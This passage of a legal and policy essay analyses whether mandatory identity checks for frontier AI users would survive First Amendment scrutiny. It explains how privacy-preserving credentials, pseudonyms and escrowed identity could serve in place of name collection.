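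Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder but regretted that it covers only researchers with federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about the machines already in use and about ways of altering DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is in charge of the policy, may also lack the money to enforce it.

Screening coverage is incomplete even among suppliers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80 percent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent should recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Foreign suppliers are harder to reach, but Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that many may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market.

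Congress could extend the duty to everyone who buys synthetic DNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that legislative text for this already exists. According to Senator Cotton's office, the bipartisan Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would direct the Commerce Department to regulate gene synthesis companies, and several of them support it.

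Checking the identity of DNA buyers burdens little or no speech because they are ordering a material. But this control is useless against cyberattacks, which don't require ordering anything. The nearest equivalent is to fix software flaws before attackers find them, and Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to do this quickly for critical infrastructure.

### How the alternatives burden speech

The government would point out that several of these measures also interfere with speech, sometimes more directly than an ID check does. A classifier that refused 0.05 percent of requests would refuse 250,000 a day, many of them lawful, if 50 million people each sent ten requests a day. Someone who has shown a passport can still ask about anything. A virologist might gladly show hers once to use the best model for her work.

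Users may not know about a restriction, in which case they have no reason to appeal it. Anthropic released Fable 5 with hidden limits on help with developing frontier AI models, and expected them to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company then apologized and agreed to make the limits visible.

Under monitoring, software scans everyone's prompts and employees sometimes read them. The nurse who asked about her blackouts might mind that more than a single ID check at sign-up.

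But under the general ID rule, the company would still use its classifiers and monitoring, and the nurse's name would be attached to the conversations it monitors. A single ID check is the lighter burden only if it frees people from the other restrictions, as the high-risk tier rule allows for some of those restrictions.

A company can block biology questions without violating the First Amendment, but a law ordering it to do so would probably face strict scrutiny. A law requiring ID after certain questions could face it too. Opponents of mandatory ID checks would therefore do better to rely on companies' voluntary safeguards and on controls over conduct, such as DNA screening.

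In a 2004 decision on a federal age-check law, the Supreme Court counted voluntary tools as alternatives. It upheld preliminary findings that filtering software was less burdensome than age checks and potentially more effective, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that filters were already part of the status quo. Congress had passed the law because it thought the problem persisted despite them.

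### Several layers of defense

Breyer's objection leads to the best defense of universal ID checks. The government can argue that every safeguard fails sometimes and that several together stop more than any one alone, without claiming that ID checks work better than classifiers or bans. Security engineers call this defense in depth, and AI companies rely on it too. Anthropic, for example, combined classifiers with training the model to decline dangerous requests and analyzing past use for signs of misuse.

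Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts at misuse. Classifiers stop 90 percent of them and account monitoring stops half of the rest, so 50 get through. If an ID check stops 60 percent of those, it prevents

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 30

more attempts and leaves 20. The figures are invented, but if even one of the 30 would have been a biological attack, most people would consider the extra layer valuable.

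The calculation assumes that the ID check works as well on people who beat the other safeguards as on everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues found that their two different kinds of detector made more independent mistakes than two similar ones, so combining the different kinds improved protection. An ID check uses entirely different information from a classifier, so it might add substantial protection. But people skilled enough to beat the first two layers may also be the most able to use someone else's documents. If the check stopped only 10 percent of them, it would prevent 5 attempts instead of 30.

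Opponents would reply that the government must justify adding ID checks, not the whole system of safeguards. A study showing that ID checks alone stop 600 of 1,000 attempts would be weak evidence of whether they stop 30 or 5 of the 50 that other safeguards miss. The burden on lawful users would be the same either way. Reliable figures may be hard to get. Shah and colleagues write that testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

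### The general ID rule under four standards

Uncertainty usually hurts the government's case, because the government bears the burden of proof under strict and intermediate scrutiny (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It also bears the burden under exacting scrutiny, the test from the donor cases. The table gives the likely result if a court applied each standard to the general ID rule today. *Paxton* and *McCullen* have separate rows because they treat alternatives so differently.

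| Standard | Likely result | Evidence the government would need |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The rule fails | Proof that no combination of narrower measures would work as well |
| Exacting scrutiny | The rule probably fails | Several real cases in which a name on file before any suspicion made a difference |
| Intermediate scrutiny as in *Paxton* | The rule could survive | Reasonable grounds to think that ID checks reduce misuse beyond what existing safeguards achieve |
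| Intermediate scrutiny as in *McCullen* | The rule probably fails | A record of serious attempts to use narrower measures, and of where they fell short |

*Brown*, the video game case, is an obstacle to the defense-in-depth argument under strict scrutiny. The industry already had a voluntary rating system, but about 20 percent of minors could still buy games rated for adults. California wanted to close that gap, but Justice Scalia wrote that the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced". The government could try to distinguish the case, because a small reduction in the risk of a pandemic is worth much more than a small reduction in game sales to minors. It would still have to explain why asking for ID only after a warning sign could not achieve the same reduction.

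The government might define its interest as tracing offenders, which would rule out alternatives such as classifiers that do not trace anyone. Other alternatives would remain. Investigators can already seek IP addresses and payment records, and requiring identification after a warning sign would give them names in the most suspicious cases. A court would also be wary of an interest defined so narrowly that only an ID rule could serve it.

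Under exacting scrutiny, the government would need a real case in which having names in advance helped, which California lacked in *Bonta*. Tumbler Ridge might be such a case. If both accounts had been tied to a verified name, OpenAI could have matched them before the attack. A company can spot a returning user this way only if it checks everyone who opens an account.

A match might not have prevented anything. OpenAI's staff had reviewed the first account and found no credible and imminent plan, so they did not refer it to the police. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer it under its revised criteria, and revising them required no ID from other users. Matching two accounts also requires only a way to tell that the same person opened both, not necessarily a name.

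*Paxton* is much more favorable to the government. Under its reasoning, good classifiers would not invalidate the ID rule, just as filters did not invalidate the Texas law. The Court also quoted *Ward* for the rule that a law's validity does not depend on whether judges agree with the legislature about "the degree to which those interests should be promoted". This lets a legislature decide that the last 50 attempts are worth pursuing, which is nearly the opposite of Scalia's answer in *Brown*. Opponents would have to argue that the rule adds nothing to existing safeguards, or that a substantial portion of its burden falls on people whose identification helps nobody.

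A judge who followed *McCullen* would ask what the government had tried first, as Roberts asked of Massachusetts. AI companies could describe their years of work on classifiers and bans. Opponents of ID checks would add that the government does not yet require ID from everyone who buys synthetic DNA, which can be used to make viruses, so it would be odd to require it from a student who asks how viruses spread.

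Congress could improve its legal position by starting with a narrower law. For two or three years, it might require ID only after serious warnings, extend DNA screening to all buyers, and have providers report how many serious incidents involved users who had never triggered a warning. If that number was high, Congress could support a later universal rule with the kind of record that Massachusetts lacked.

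## How a credential proves a fact without revealing a name

Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on ways to recognize a returning user, or check a fact about someone, without learning their name. The credential rule would let users rely on one of these methods, the privacy-preserving credential, instead of giving an AI company a passport.

### Issuers, holders and verifiers

The issuer of a digital credential, such as a motor vehicle office, checks a person's documents and signs a set of facts about that person. The holder keeps the credential in a phone app called a wallet. The verifier, here an AI company that wants to know something about the holder, can check the signature against the issuer's published key without contacting the issuer.

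Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential show some facts and withhold others. *EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials* (Lehmann, 2026) explains how this works in the European Union's planned identity wallets. The issuer adds a random number to each fact and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. The issuer then signs the list of codes. To prove her nationality, the holder reveals that fact and its random number. The verifier recalculates the code and checks that it is on the signed list, but cannot learn her name or birth date from the other codes.

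The verifier also receives the signature, a long number unique to the credential. If the nurse who asked about her blackouts used the same credential at a chatbot company and an online pharmacy, the two could compare signatures and discover that they shared a customer. The issuer, which knows her name, could recognize the signature too. A credential therefore also needs unlinkability, meaning that nobody can match two uses of it to each other or to the person who received it.

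Giving each wallet a batch of single-use credentials with different signatures partly solves this, because the pharmacy and the chatbot company then have no shared signature to compare. But an issuer that kept a list of the signatures it gave the nurse could still identify her if the chatbot company handed over the one it received. For this reason, *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* rates batches as less private than credentials that never reveal the signature.

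### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. In a standard illustration, a color-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. His friend wants to prove that the colors differ without telling him which ball is which. The man hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. The friend then says whether he swapped them. A bluffer would be right half the time, so the chance of passing 20 rounds by luck is about one in a million. The man becomes convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

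Digital versions replace the balls with mathematical challenges. A long exchange would be slow over the internet, so the holder's phone usually generates the challenges itself by hashing its earlier steps, then sends the whole proof in one message. The phone cannot choose easy challenges, because any change to those steps changes the hash.

An anonymous credential uses such a proof to hide the issuer's signature. Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, trace the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum in 1985. If the nurse wanted to prove to an AI company on December 5, 2026, that she was an adult, the process would go roughly as follows:

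1. Her phone generates a long random secret, *s*. It sends the issuer a commitment to *s*, which is a code that fixes the number without revealing it.
2. The issuer checks her passport and signs her name, birth date and nationality together with the commitment.
3. The AI company asks for proof of age and sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can record her answer and reuse it.
4. Her phone proves that it has a valid signature from the issuer on a set of facts, and that the birth date among them is December 5, 2008, or earlier.
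5. The company's software checks the proof.

The company learns that the statement is true and, in most designs, which authority issued the credential. It doesn't learn her name, her exact age or the signature. Her next proof will look completely different, so the proofs would not help the issuer and the company connect her to the account, even if they combined their records.

### Pseudonyms and bans

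Complete unlinkability would make it impossible to ban anyone, because a banned user would look like a new one. A service-specific pseudonym solves this by giving each person a code that is always the same at one service but that nobody can match to their codes elsewhere. The wallet calculates it as

N = PRF(*s*, service, period).

A PRF, or pseudorandom function, scrambles its inputs using a key, which here is the secret *s*. The same key and inputs always produce the same result, but nobody without the key can predict the result or work out the key from it. The phone sends N along with a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated N from the *s* in a validly signed credential, so the holder cannot make up a code.

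*A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) describes a version that uses powers of numbers. In a toy example, a hash turns the service and period into a base *b*, and the pseudonym N is the remainder when *b*^*s* is divided by 23, where *s* is the user's secret. If *s* is 3 and the base for OpenAI is 4, then 4³ = 64, and the user's pseudonym at OpenAI is the remainder, 18.

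OpenAI bans the user with number 18 for writing malware. The user returns with a new email address and a different payment card. The base is still 4 and the issuer has signed only one secret for this person, so the phone again produces 18 and OpenAI refuses the account. At Anthropic the base is 8, and 8³ = 512 leaves a remainder of 6. The two companies cannot tell that 18 and 6 belong to the same person. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits, since anyone could guess a secret as small as 3.

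The period determines how long a ban lasts. If the period is a calendar year, the base changes on January 1, perhaps to 13. The user's pseudonym then becomes 12, and the ban lapses. To make a ban last, the company has to keep the period fixed, which also lets it link everything the user does there for as long as the ban system runs. Patrick Tsang and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2007, in which users prove in zero knowledge that none of the entries on a ban list came from their secret. The computation required grows with the length of the list.

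Pseudonyms work only if nobody can get a second secret. The issuer therefore has to make sure that a renewed credential keeps the old *s*, even though the issuer never sees it. If a user loses both the phone and any backup, issuing a new secret would cancel every ban on that user, but refusing would lock out an innocent person. Someone with passports from two countries might also get two secrets.

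Anyone who obtained the nurse's secret *s* could calculate her pseudonym at every service and look for matches in old records. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that such a leak can break unlinkability retroactively. A powerful quantum computer could do the same to the version based on powers, but Mayrhofer and colleagues also describe a version built on a keyed hash that avoids the quantum weakness.

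### Revocation

An issuer may need to cancel a credential before it expires, for example after someone steals a phone. The simplest method is to put a web address in each credential where verifiers can look up its status. *Privacy Friendly Digital Identity Wallets?* (Hoepman, 2024) points out that this undoes the privacy protection, because the issuer sees a request every time someone uses the credential.

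A more private method has the issuer publish an accumulator, a compact mathematical summary of all valid credentials. The holder proves in zero knowledge that her credential is included, without revealing which one it is. Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published an efficient design in 2002, and research continues, most recently in *ShadowPath* (2026). Moro (2026) notes that revocation adds to the work a phone must finish within a few seconds.

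An issuer can also make credentials expire quickly instead of revoking them. The EU's age-verification system does this, with a recommended limit of three months. The European Commission's *Threat Model* justifies the choice partly on the grounds that a yes-or-no answer about age has low stakes, and it advises adding revocation for more serious decisions. Those presumably include whether to give someone access to a model that can write working exploits.

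### Escrowed identity

Police cannot identify a suspect from a pseudonym alone. Escrowed identity adds a name that nobody can read until certain conditions are met. The holder's phone encrypts her name with the public key of a trustee, such as a court or an independent agency. The phone also proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted name is the one the issuer signed, so she cannot substitute a false one. The AI company stores the encrypted name next to her pseudonym but cannot decrypt it. If investigators obtain an order, the company hands over the encrypted name and the trustee decrypts it.

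Camenisch and Lysyanskaya included optional escrow in a credential system they published in 2001. Designers can also split the escrow key, for example so that at least three of five trustees must cooperate to reveal a name.

Cryptography can prevent anyone without the key from revealing a name, but whether an order to reveal one is justified depends on the trustees and the law that governs them. A trustee with the whole key could reveal every name in the system, and so could a hacker who stole it. Escrow therefore keeps people anonymous to the company and other users, but only conditionally anonymous to the government.

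### Credentials and KYC tasks

The table compares what a government or an AI company might want from an identity check with what a credential can do.

| Task | Possible without giving the company a name? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Checking age | Yes | A birth date signed by the issuer |
| Checking nationality | Yes | An issuer that has verified nationality |
| Allowing one account per person | Yes | One secret per person |
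| Checking that someone is not on a list | Partly | A comparison by the issuer or the phone |
| Enforcing a lasting ban | Yes, at one service | A fixed period and no second secret |
| Tracing an offender | Only with escrow | A trustee who can open the name |
| Detecting intent | No | Impossible with an identity check too |

In June 2026, the most important use of such a credential would have been proving nationality. With a credential based on their passports, Americans could have proved their citizenship and kept their access to Anthropic's two suspended models without revealing their names.

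Checking a list is easy if it contains pseudonyms or credential numbers, but sanctions lists contain names, often with several spellings and sometimes without a birth date. A phone could prove that its owner's name does not exactly match any entry, but close matches usually need human judgment. The issuer, which already knows the name, could do the screening and sign the result, though it would have to repeat this often because the lists change.

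A ban under this system applies at only one company. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to calculate pseudonyms from a shared service name, such as "frontier AI", and exchange lists of banned users. But that would also let them match all their other customers, which service-specific pseudonyms are supposed to prevent.

A credential that hides a customer's name cannot satisfy a duty to know that name, so Mayrhofer and colleagues exclude know-your-customer (KYC) checks from their design. In *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets*, Bormann and Lehmann (2026) describe a spectrum from opening a bank account to proving one's age, and expect anonymous credentials to be most useful near the age end. The uses of an AI identity check also fall at different points on that spectrum, from limiting mass account creation, which requires no names, to tracing a hacker, which requires them.

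### Europe's age app and identity wallets

The EU has the most ambitious public project. The European Commission (2026) recommended in April that member states quickly introduce age-verification apps, either standalone or as part of their identity wallets. The Commission supplies a blueprint, with sample software, for each country to adapt. France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland have been testing it during 2026, according to the Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*.

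An issuer checks the user's age once and sends the app a batch of about 30 signed, single-use proofs, each containing only the fact that the user is over a certain age. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the specification only recommended zero-knowledge proofs and relied on batches of proofs that an issuer and a website could link by working together (EDRi's *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns*). The Commission's August 2026 revision made zero-knowledge proofs the standard method, but websites must still accept the single-use proofs because some phones cannot produce zero-knowledge ones.

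The implementation has lagged behind the specification. Daly Barnett of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote that month in Techdirt's *Zero Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (2026) that only a closed demonstration build had zero-knowledge proofs enabled, and that a researcher had bypassed the app with a quickly built browser extension. Amprazis (2026), in *Επαλήθευση ηλικίας στην ΕΕ*, also reported a security researcher's claim to have bypassed the app twice. These attacks targeted the software around the proofs and did not break the cryptography. They could still let a child onto a restricted website, but developers can fix such faults without redesigning the system.

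The Commission's threat model rates the remaining risk as medium for nine of 24 threats and above medium for none. Those ratings assume that each country completes a long list of security work that the sample software leaves out. EDRi reports that several governments do not intend to follow the specification and that Denmark's app contains proprietary code that outsiders cannot inspect. It adds that Belgium and Austria are considering rules that would require people to provide their legal identity to use social media or video platforms, so a country that builds a private age check may later require people to identify themselves.

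The broader identity wallets, which every member state must offer by the end of 2026, do not yet use anonymous credentials. According to Lehmann, this is because official uses require standardized cryptography and the wallets must tie each credential to a key inside a secure chip in the phone. Those chips support only ECDSA, a common signature method that was not designed for zero-knowledge proofs. The first wallets therefore rely on batches of single-use credentials, although EU law calls for unlinkability. A European standards body is working on two zero-knowledge methods for a later version.

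### Mobile driver's licenses and Google's age proofs

More than a dozen US states issue mobile driver's licenses, which put the plastic card's contents on a phone in an international standard format. Each fact has its own field, so a holder can reveal that she is over 21 without revealing her address. But a verifier that receives the same signed data twice can recognize it, as with any ordinary signature.

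Frigo and shelat, both at Google, found a way to add zero-knowledge proofs without replacing the chips or changing how states issue licenses. The secure chip makes an ordinary ECDSA signature, and the phone's main processor then proves that the signature and the license are valid without revealing either. A proof about one signature takes 60 milliseconds, and the full process for a mobile license takes about 1.2 seconds on a phone. They cite designs from 2015 and 2016 that also worked with standard signatures but took roughly one to three minutes.

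Google added age proofs based on this design to Google Wallet in 2025, as Mohnblatt described in a blog post. The EU app uses the same proof system. According to the Commission, the security company Trail of Bits, the nonprofit ISRG and a panel of academics reviewed it in 2025, and the developers fixed the problems they found. In March 2026, however, *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* described Google's approach as highly complex and not yet verified by the research community.

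Lehmann also considers the complexity a challenge for security and standardization. By her rough estimates, such a proof takes about 400 milliseconds and 300 kilobytes. BBS, a signature method that suits zero-knowledge proofs much better, would need about 10 milliseconds and one kilobyte if secure chips supported a compatible method. If only the issuer switches to BBS and phones keep their current chips, the proof becomes simpler but still takes about 400 milliseconds. Any of these would be fast enough for opening a chatbot account, so speed is no longer the main obstacle.

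### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. The researchers, from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organizations, worried that AI would let a few people run huge numbers of convincing fake accounts. Under their proposal, an issuer must give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder must also have a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody should be able to link these pseudonyms, even if services and issuers cooperate.

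A company could then limit each person to one account and keep a banned user from returning. This suits the problem of fraudulent accounts better than a passport check, because a distillation campaign depends on having many accounts, not on anyone's name.

Adler and colleagues warn that such a system could exclude people or give issuers and services too much power. A mistaken ban would be especially serious because the user could not start again with a new account. They suggest using several issuers, limiting the total number of credentials each person can obtain, and building on existing documents such as digital driver's licenses.

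The proposal has not become a general login system, but related work continues. Lehmann lists draft internet standards for BBS-based pseudonyms, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (from Apple and Cloudflare), and Anonymous Credit Tokens (from Google). The last two can limit how often someone uses a service without identifying them. Neither proves by itself that each person has only one credential, so an issuer would still have to check that.

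### Lending, selling and copying

A willing adult can defeat most of these systems. In the EU app, a parent can approve an age check for a child sitting nearby, or enroll the child's phone with their own identity. The threat model also describes a business in which adults are paid to supply proofs for other people's devices. The app limits this with short expiry dates, small batches and a test that the phone is near the browser, but the Commission accepts that these measures cannot stop two people cooperating in the same room. The Commission rejected a face scan at every use as too invasive.

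Copying is a greater danger because it scales. Frigo and shelat explain that when someone copies an ordinary credential, the issuer can identify and revoke it, but when the credential is anonymous, the issuer can't tell which one to revoke. The usual defense is to keep a key inside the phone's secure chip, so that anyone selling a credential has to hand over the phone too.

Pseudonyms add some protection because if the nurse lent her credential to a hacker and OpenAI banned him, she would lose her own access too. The EU app deliberately omits pseudonyms because its designers did not want websites to recognize returning visitors, so one adult could use it to open many accounts at an AI company. A legislature that copied the European design would get a private age check but no way to enforce bans.

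### Collusion between issuer and verifier

Barnett argues that the issuer could track every use of an age credential and could be pressured to cut someone off from the internet. The tracking concern is justified when the verifier checks each credential with the issuer, but it doesn't apply to all zero-knowledge systems. In the EU design, websites never contact the issuer, and a zero-knowledge proof gives them nothing to match against the issuer's records. The ordinary fallback proofs are weaker, because an issuer that secretly kept copies of them could identify users with a website's help.

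The concern that issuers could cut people off is harder to answer. An issuer that knows only a person's name can refuse to renew their credential, and with a three-month limit it would have that chance four times a year.

Other data can also reveal a user. EDRi points out that a single organization may both issue the proofs and run the app, and that network traffic or the timing of requests might connect them. An AI company also has the user's IP address and perhaps their payment card details. If the nurse mentions her hospital and job title in a conversation, those details can identify her whatever credential she used.

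### Phones and the first ID check

Secure chips and checks against tampering make a credential depend on particular phones. One common way for an issuer to check that the wallet app is genuine is through a Google or Apple service. A developer objected to that dependence in *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a post on the EU project's discussion page. Bednar, in *EU Age Control*, complains that relying on Google and Apple shuts out alternatives such as GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android. The Commission lists the two companies' services only as examples, but each country must use something that does the same job. People without a suitable smartphone cannot use the app.

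Someone also has to check the user's identity before issuing a credential. In the EU system, people can use an existing electronic ID or scan the chip in a passport or identity card. After a scan, the app compares a live image of the user's face with the photo on the document, and the specification requires a match of at least 98 percent. The sample software runs this check entirely on the phone. It does not meet the EU's own assurance standard because the phone's owner can manipulate the check and the issuer gets no independent evidence of it.

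The nurse would still show her passport to an issuer, but the issuer would not need to know that she uses a chatbot, and the AI company would not need to see the passport. A breach at the issuer could expose her document but not her conversations. Adults without a current photo ID would not benefit, since they could not pass the issuer's check unless the law let issuers accept other evidence.

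## Whether such credentials change the legal balance

Whether Congress chose the general ID rule or the credential rule for the same models and users, the nurse who asked about her blackouts would have to prove something before she could type her question. The AI company would have her name under the general ID rule, and a mathematical proof and perhaps a pseudonym under the credential rule.

Such credentials make a universal check easier to defend in court, because each user discloses less information. They also make it harder to defend a law that requires users' names, because its opponents can point to a less revealing method.

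### How credentials help the government

The cases on anonymous leaflets and donor lists concerned people whose names someone would learn. If neither the AI company nor the government learns the nurse's name, she has little basis for claiming compelled disclosure, and a court would have little reason to apply exacting scrutiny. The government could also argue that the credential burdens her less than the Texas law burdens adults, since a pornography site may see a visitor's entire driver's license.

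The government could also show that anonymous credentials work in practice. Cloudflare and Apple use Privacy Pass, the most widely deployed standard for them, which the cryptographer Matthew Green describes in Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* (2026). In *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification* (2025), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin calls the basic technology for a private age check straightforward, though he thinks the legal, economic and social obstacles may be insurmountable in some countries.

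Cryptographic credentials may not make users more willing to complete an identity check. In the film-clip experiment, a promise to delete the data barely changed how many people finished a government-ID check, and users may trust a cryptographic proof no more than a promise. A judge could still count the credentials in the government's favor, because they limit what can happen to users whether or not users trust them.

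However, a universal check that uses such credentials is still poorly tailored, because a credential reveals no more about the nurse's intentions than a passport does.

### How credentials help opponents of a name requirement

If Congress chose the general ID rule, opponents would say it should have let people use credentials. The government would cite footnote 14 of *Paxton*, which let Texas rely on IDs and transactional data even if face scans were more private. A judge who followed the footnote would ask only whether showing a passport was an excessive burden.

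Opponents could avoid the footnote by arguing that part of the rule's burden serves no purpose, rather than that the government had alternatives. *Paxton* kept *Ward*'s rule that a law fails if a substantial portion of its burden does not advance its goal. If the goal is to limit each person to one account, and a pseudonym can do that, recording the nurse's name burdens her without advancing the goal. The government would reply that Texas sites also receive names they do not need. But Texas forbids those sites to keep identifying information, while the general ID rule requires that it be kept.

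Opponents might also make a weaker argument, that the footnote reflects the technology of 2025. Justice Thomas refused to treat the internet cases of 1997 and 2004 as a complete framework because the internet had changed so much since 1999, when only two in five American households had internet access at home. Similarly, a burden that was acceptable when Texas had no digital ID to offer might seem excessive once most phones can prove a fact about their owner without revealing a name. But the footnote rests on a legal rule about means, which does not depend on how good the alternatives are.

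*McCullen* would help opponents more. The government would have to show that it had seriously considered credentials and explain why they would not work. Massachusetts lost that case partly because other jurisdictions managed with narrower laws, and opponents could point to Florida, which already requires pornography sites to offer an anonymous way to prove age. The government could answer that researchers have bypassed the EU's age app, and good evidence that people would share or copy credentials might be enough to meet its burden.

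An older case, *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), has closer facts. Colorado required people who collected signatures for ballot initiatives to wear a name badge and to attach an affidavit with their name and address to each section of the petition. The Supreme Court struck down the badge requirement, partly because the affidavit already let the state find anyone who broke the law. Unlike the affidavit, the badge also exposed a collector's name while she was talking to a stranger, when the reaction to her message might be most intense.

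Escrowed identity resembles the affidavit, since officials can find the name later without anyone attaching it to the conversation. But the case also helps the government, because Colorado still received every circulator's name and nobody asked the Supreme Court to review the affidavit requirement. The Court was also protecting core political speech, which is only part of what people do with an AI model.

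Exacting scrutiny would also favor opponents. California argued in *Bonta* that asking a charity for its donor list during an investigation would tip the charity off. The Court found this concern unsubstantiated and said it could not justify "indiscriminate collection" in any event, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2021) explained. California's argument would be even weaker with escrow, because investigators could obtain a name without contacting the user.

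The choice of standard also determines which comparison a judge makes. In the earlier hypothetical, the general ID rule drove away about 2.5 million lawful users and stopped 300 misusers, or about 8,300 lawful users for each misuser. Suppose the credential rule would drive away 1 million and stop 200. Requiring names would then drive away another 1.5 million lawful users to stop another 100 misusers, or 15,000 for each. A judge applying *Paxton* would compare the general ID rule with no rule and consider the lower figure, while a judge following *McCullen* or *Bonta* would compare it with the credential rule and consider the higher one.

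### Defining the government's interest

The benefit of collecting names depends on the government's goal. A lasting pseudonym, for example, can keep banned users out of a service without revealing their names. A newer design, *zk-promises*, lets a service penalize or ban an anonymous user by sending an update to a record on the user's device. Before logging in again, the user has to prove that the device has recently checked for updates, perhaps within the past day.

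Both methods fail if someone can get a second credential, which Bellovin considers impossible to prevent where several kinds of ID are accepted. This is an argument for collecting names, because a company that records names and birth dates might notice that two documents belong to the same person, but could not link two unrelated pseudonyms.

If the government wants to exclude a class of people, such as foreign nationals, a credential that proves citizenship is enough. A law that also demanded the citizen's name would need another purpose.

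An ordinary anonymous credential cannot help investigators trace offenders, so a legislature that wants users' names has a reason to describe its interest as tracing. If Congress passed the general ID rule with a finding that banned users keep coming back, opponents could offer the credential rule as a substitute. If the finding were instead that investigators cannot identify hackers, opponents would have to offer escrow.

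Congress could define its interest as knowing who uses frontier models. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own checks, writing that responsibility "starts with knowing who is using it". As a legal interest, this would make identification both the means and the goal, so no alternative to identification could satisfy it. A court should ask why the government needs to know who the users are. In *Bonta* the justices looked at how seldom California's investigators had used the donor lists, and a judge could likewise ask how many investigations of AI misuse had failed because investigators lacked a name.

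Janet Zhang and Bellovin's *Preventing Intimate Image Abuse* (2023) details an escrow system for identifying people who post intimate images without consent. No single organization could identify anyone. After a judge issued a warrant, one organization would hand over an encrypted file, a second would decrypt it to obtain a pseudonym, and a third would match the pseudonym to a name.

Writing before *Paxton*, they thought that a law requiring this system on all websites would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny, if that standard applied, partly because it would endanger anonymous political speech. They believed the law could pass exacting scrutiny, but only because the victims' right to sexual privacy weighed against the right to anonymity. Preventing cyberattacks is an important interest, but it is not a competing individual right like sexual privacy, so their argument only partly supports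 an AI escrow law.

They also considered intermediate scrutiny too weak for their system, because the system would lift anonymity only for one kind of content. Congress would face a similar difficulty with AI. If officials could open the escrow for any offense, the nurse would have little anonymity left. If they could open it only for conversations on certain subjects, the law would start to look content-based. Letting them open it only for crimes of conduct, such as breaking into a computer, would avoid most of the problem.

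Even a narrow escrow law would restore part of the burden that credentials remove. The nurse might still hesitate to ask how to complain about the agency that licenses her, knowing the government could unseal her name. But her name would be safer than in the AI company's files, and officials would have to persuade someone outside the company to read it. A law concerned only with age would gain nothing from escrow. In a July 2026 post on a cryptography mailing list, *Anonymous age verification*, Bellovin called the component that unmasks users an unwanted feature for age verification.

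### Credentials that companies do not accept

OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain on their help pages why they refuse digital IDs. They may worry about forgeries or want a printed portrait to compare with a selfie. Green wrote that he has a digital driver's license on his iPhone and "can't really do anything with it".

The companies are free to refuse the credentials, but their refusal would matter if Congress adopted the credential rule. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court left aside the digital ID that Texas had not yet issued. A court should treat a credential that no provider accepts the same way, and judge the burden as if users had to show a physical ID. The government would have little basis for blaming the companies, since users would need to pass a check only because of the law, and a company that faces penalties for letting the wrong person in has every reason to insist on the document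 it trusts most.

The refusal could also help the government defend the general ID rule. The government could argue that credentials are not a realistic alternative if OpenAI and Anthropic will not accept them. That argument would be fair if the companies had tested credentials and found them insecure, but much less persuasive if they had never built the software to read them.

### Three objections

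Some critics object that easy, private checks will encourage governments to demand more of them. In the March 2026 post on Cryptography Engineering, Green counted age-verification laws in 25 US states and at least a dozen countries, and noted that checks meant for pornography were already appearing on social media. If a credential made each check a tenth as burdensome but 20 times as many services required one, the total burden would double.

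Bellovin gives a technical reason why age credentials spread to other uses. People will lend a credential that only proves their age, because they have little to lose. They will guard it more carefully if it also gives access to their bank account, so a secure system needs other uses. The more uses a credential has, the more a person loses if a government revokes it.

The government would correctly answer that a court reviews one law at a time and that each new check would need its own justification. But *Paxton* relied heavily on custom, so every check that people accept makes the next one look more ordinary. A legislature could slow the spread of these checks by forbidding services to ask for a credential unless a law requires it. Verifiers in places without comprehensive privacy laws now face few limits on what they may ask, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) pointed out in 2025.

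A second objection is that credentials do not help people without documents or phones. Bellovin describes Chris, a hypothetical older person who does not drive and lives with an adult child in the rural United States. Chris would have to find an old birth certificate and other papers, then ask for a ride of 80 kilometers or more to a motor vehicle office. Chris might also have to use a library computer, which is a poor place to store a private key.

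Supporters can reply that Chris would be no better off under the general ID rule, which also requires the document. Issuers could accept other evidence, such as school records or a sworn statement from someone who knows the applicant. But each additional kind of evidence makes it easier for one person to obtain two credentials, which weakens bans. A legislature would have to decide how many returning offenders it would tolerate to avoid excluding people like Chris.

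The last objection is that the nurse needs an issuer's approval before she can ask her question, however little she reveals. Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi warn in *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification* that credentials tied to central authorities create new points of control. The EFF makes a similar argument and cites an open letter in which more than 400 security researchers oppose age checks.

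The Age Verification Providers Association replied that the letter criticizes the whole field based on its worst, most centralized designs (AVPA (2026), *AVPA responds to criticisms from computer scientists*). Its members sell age checks, but the association is right that several issuers could share the work and that none of them needs to learn where people use their credentials. Congress could also require issuers to approve everyone who meets fixed conditions.

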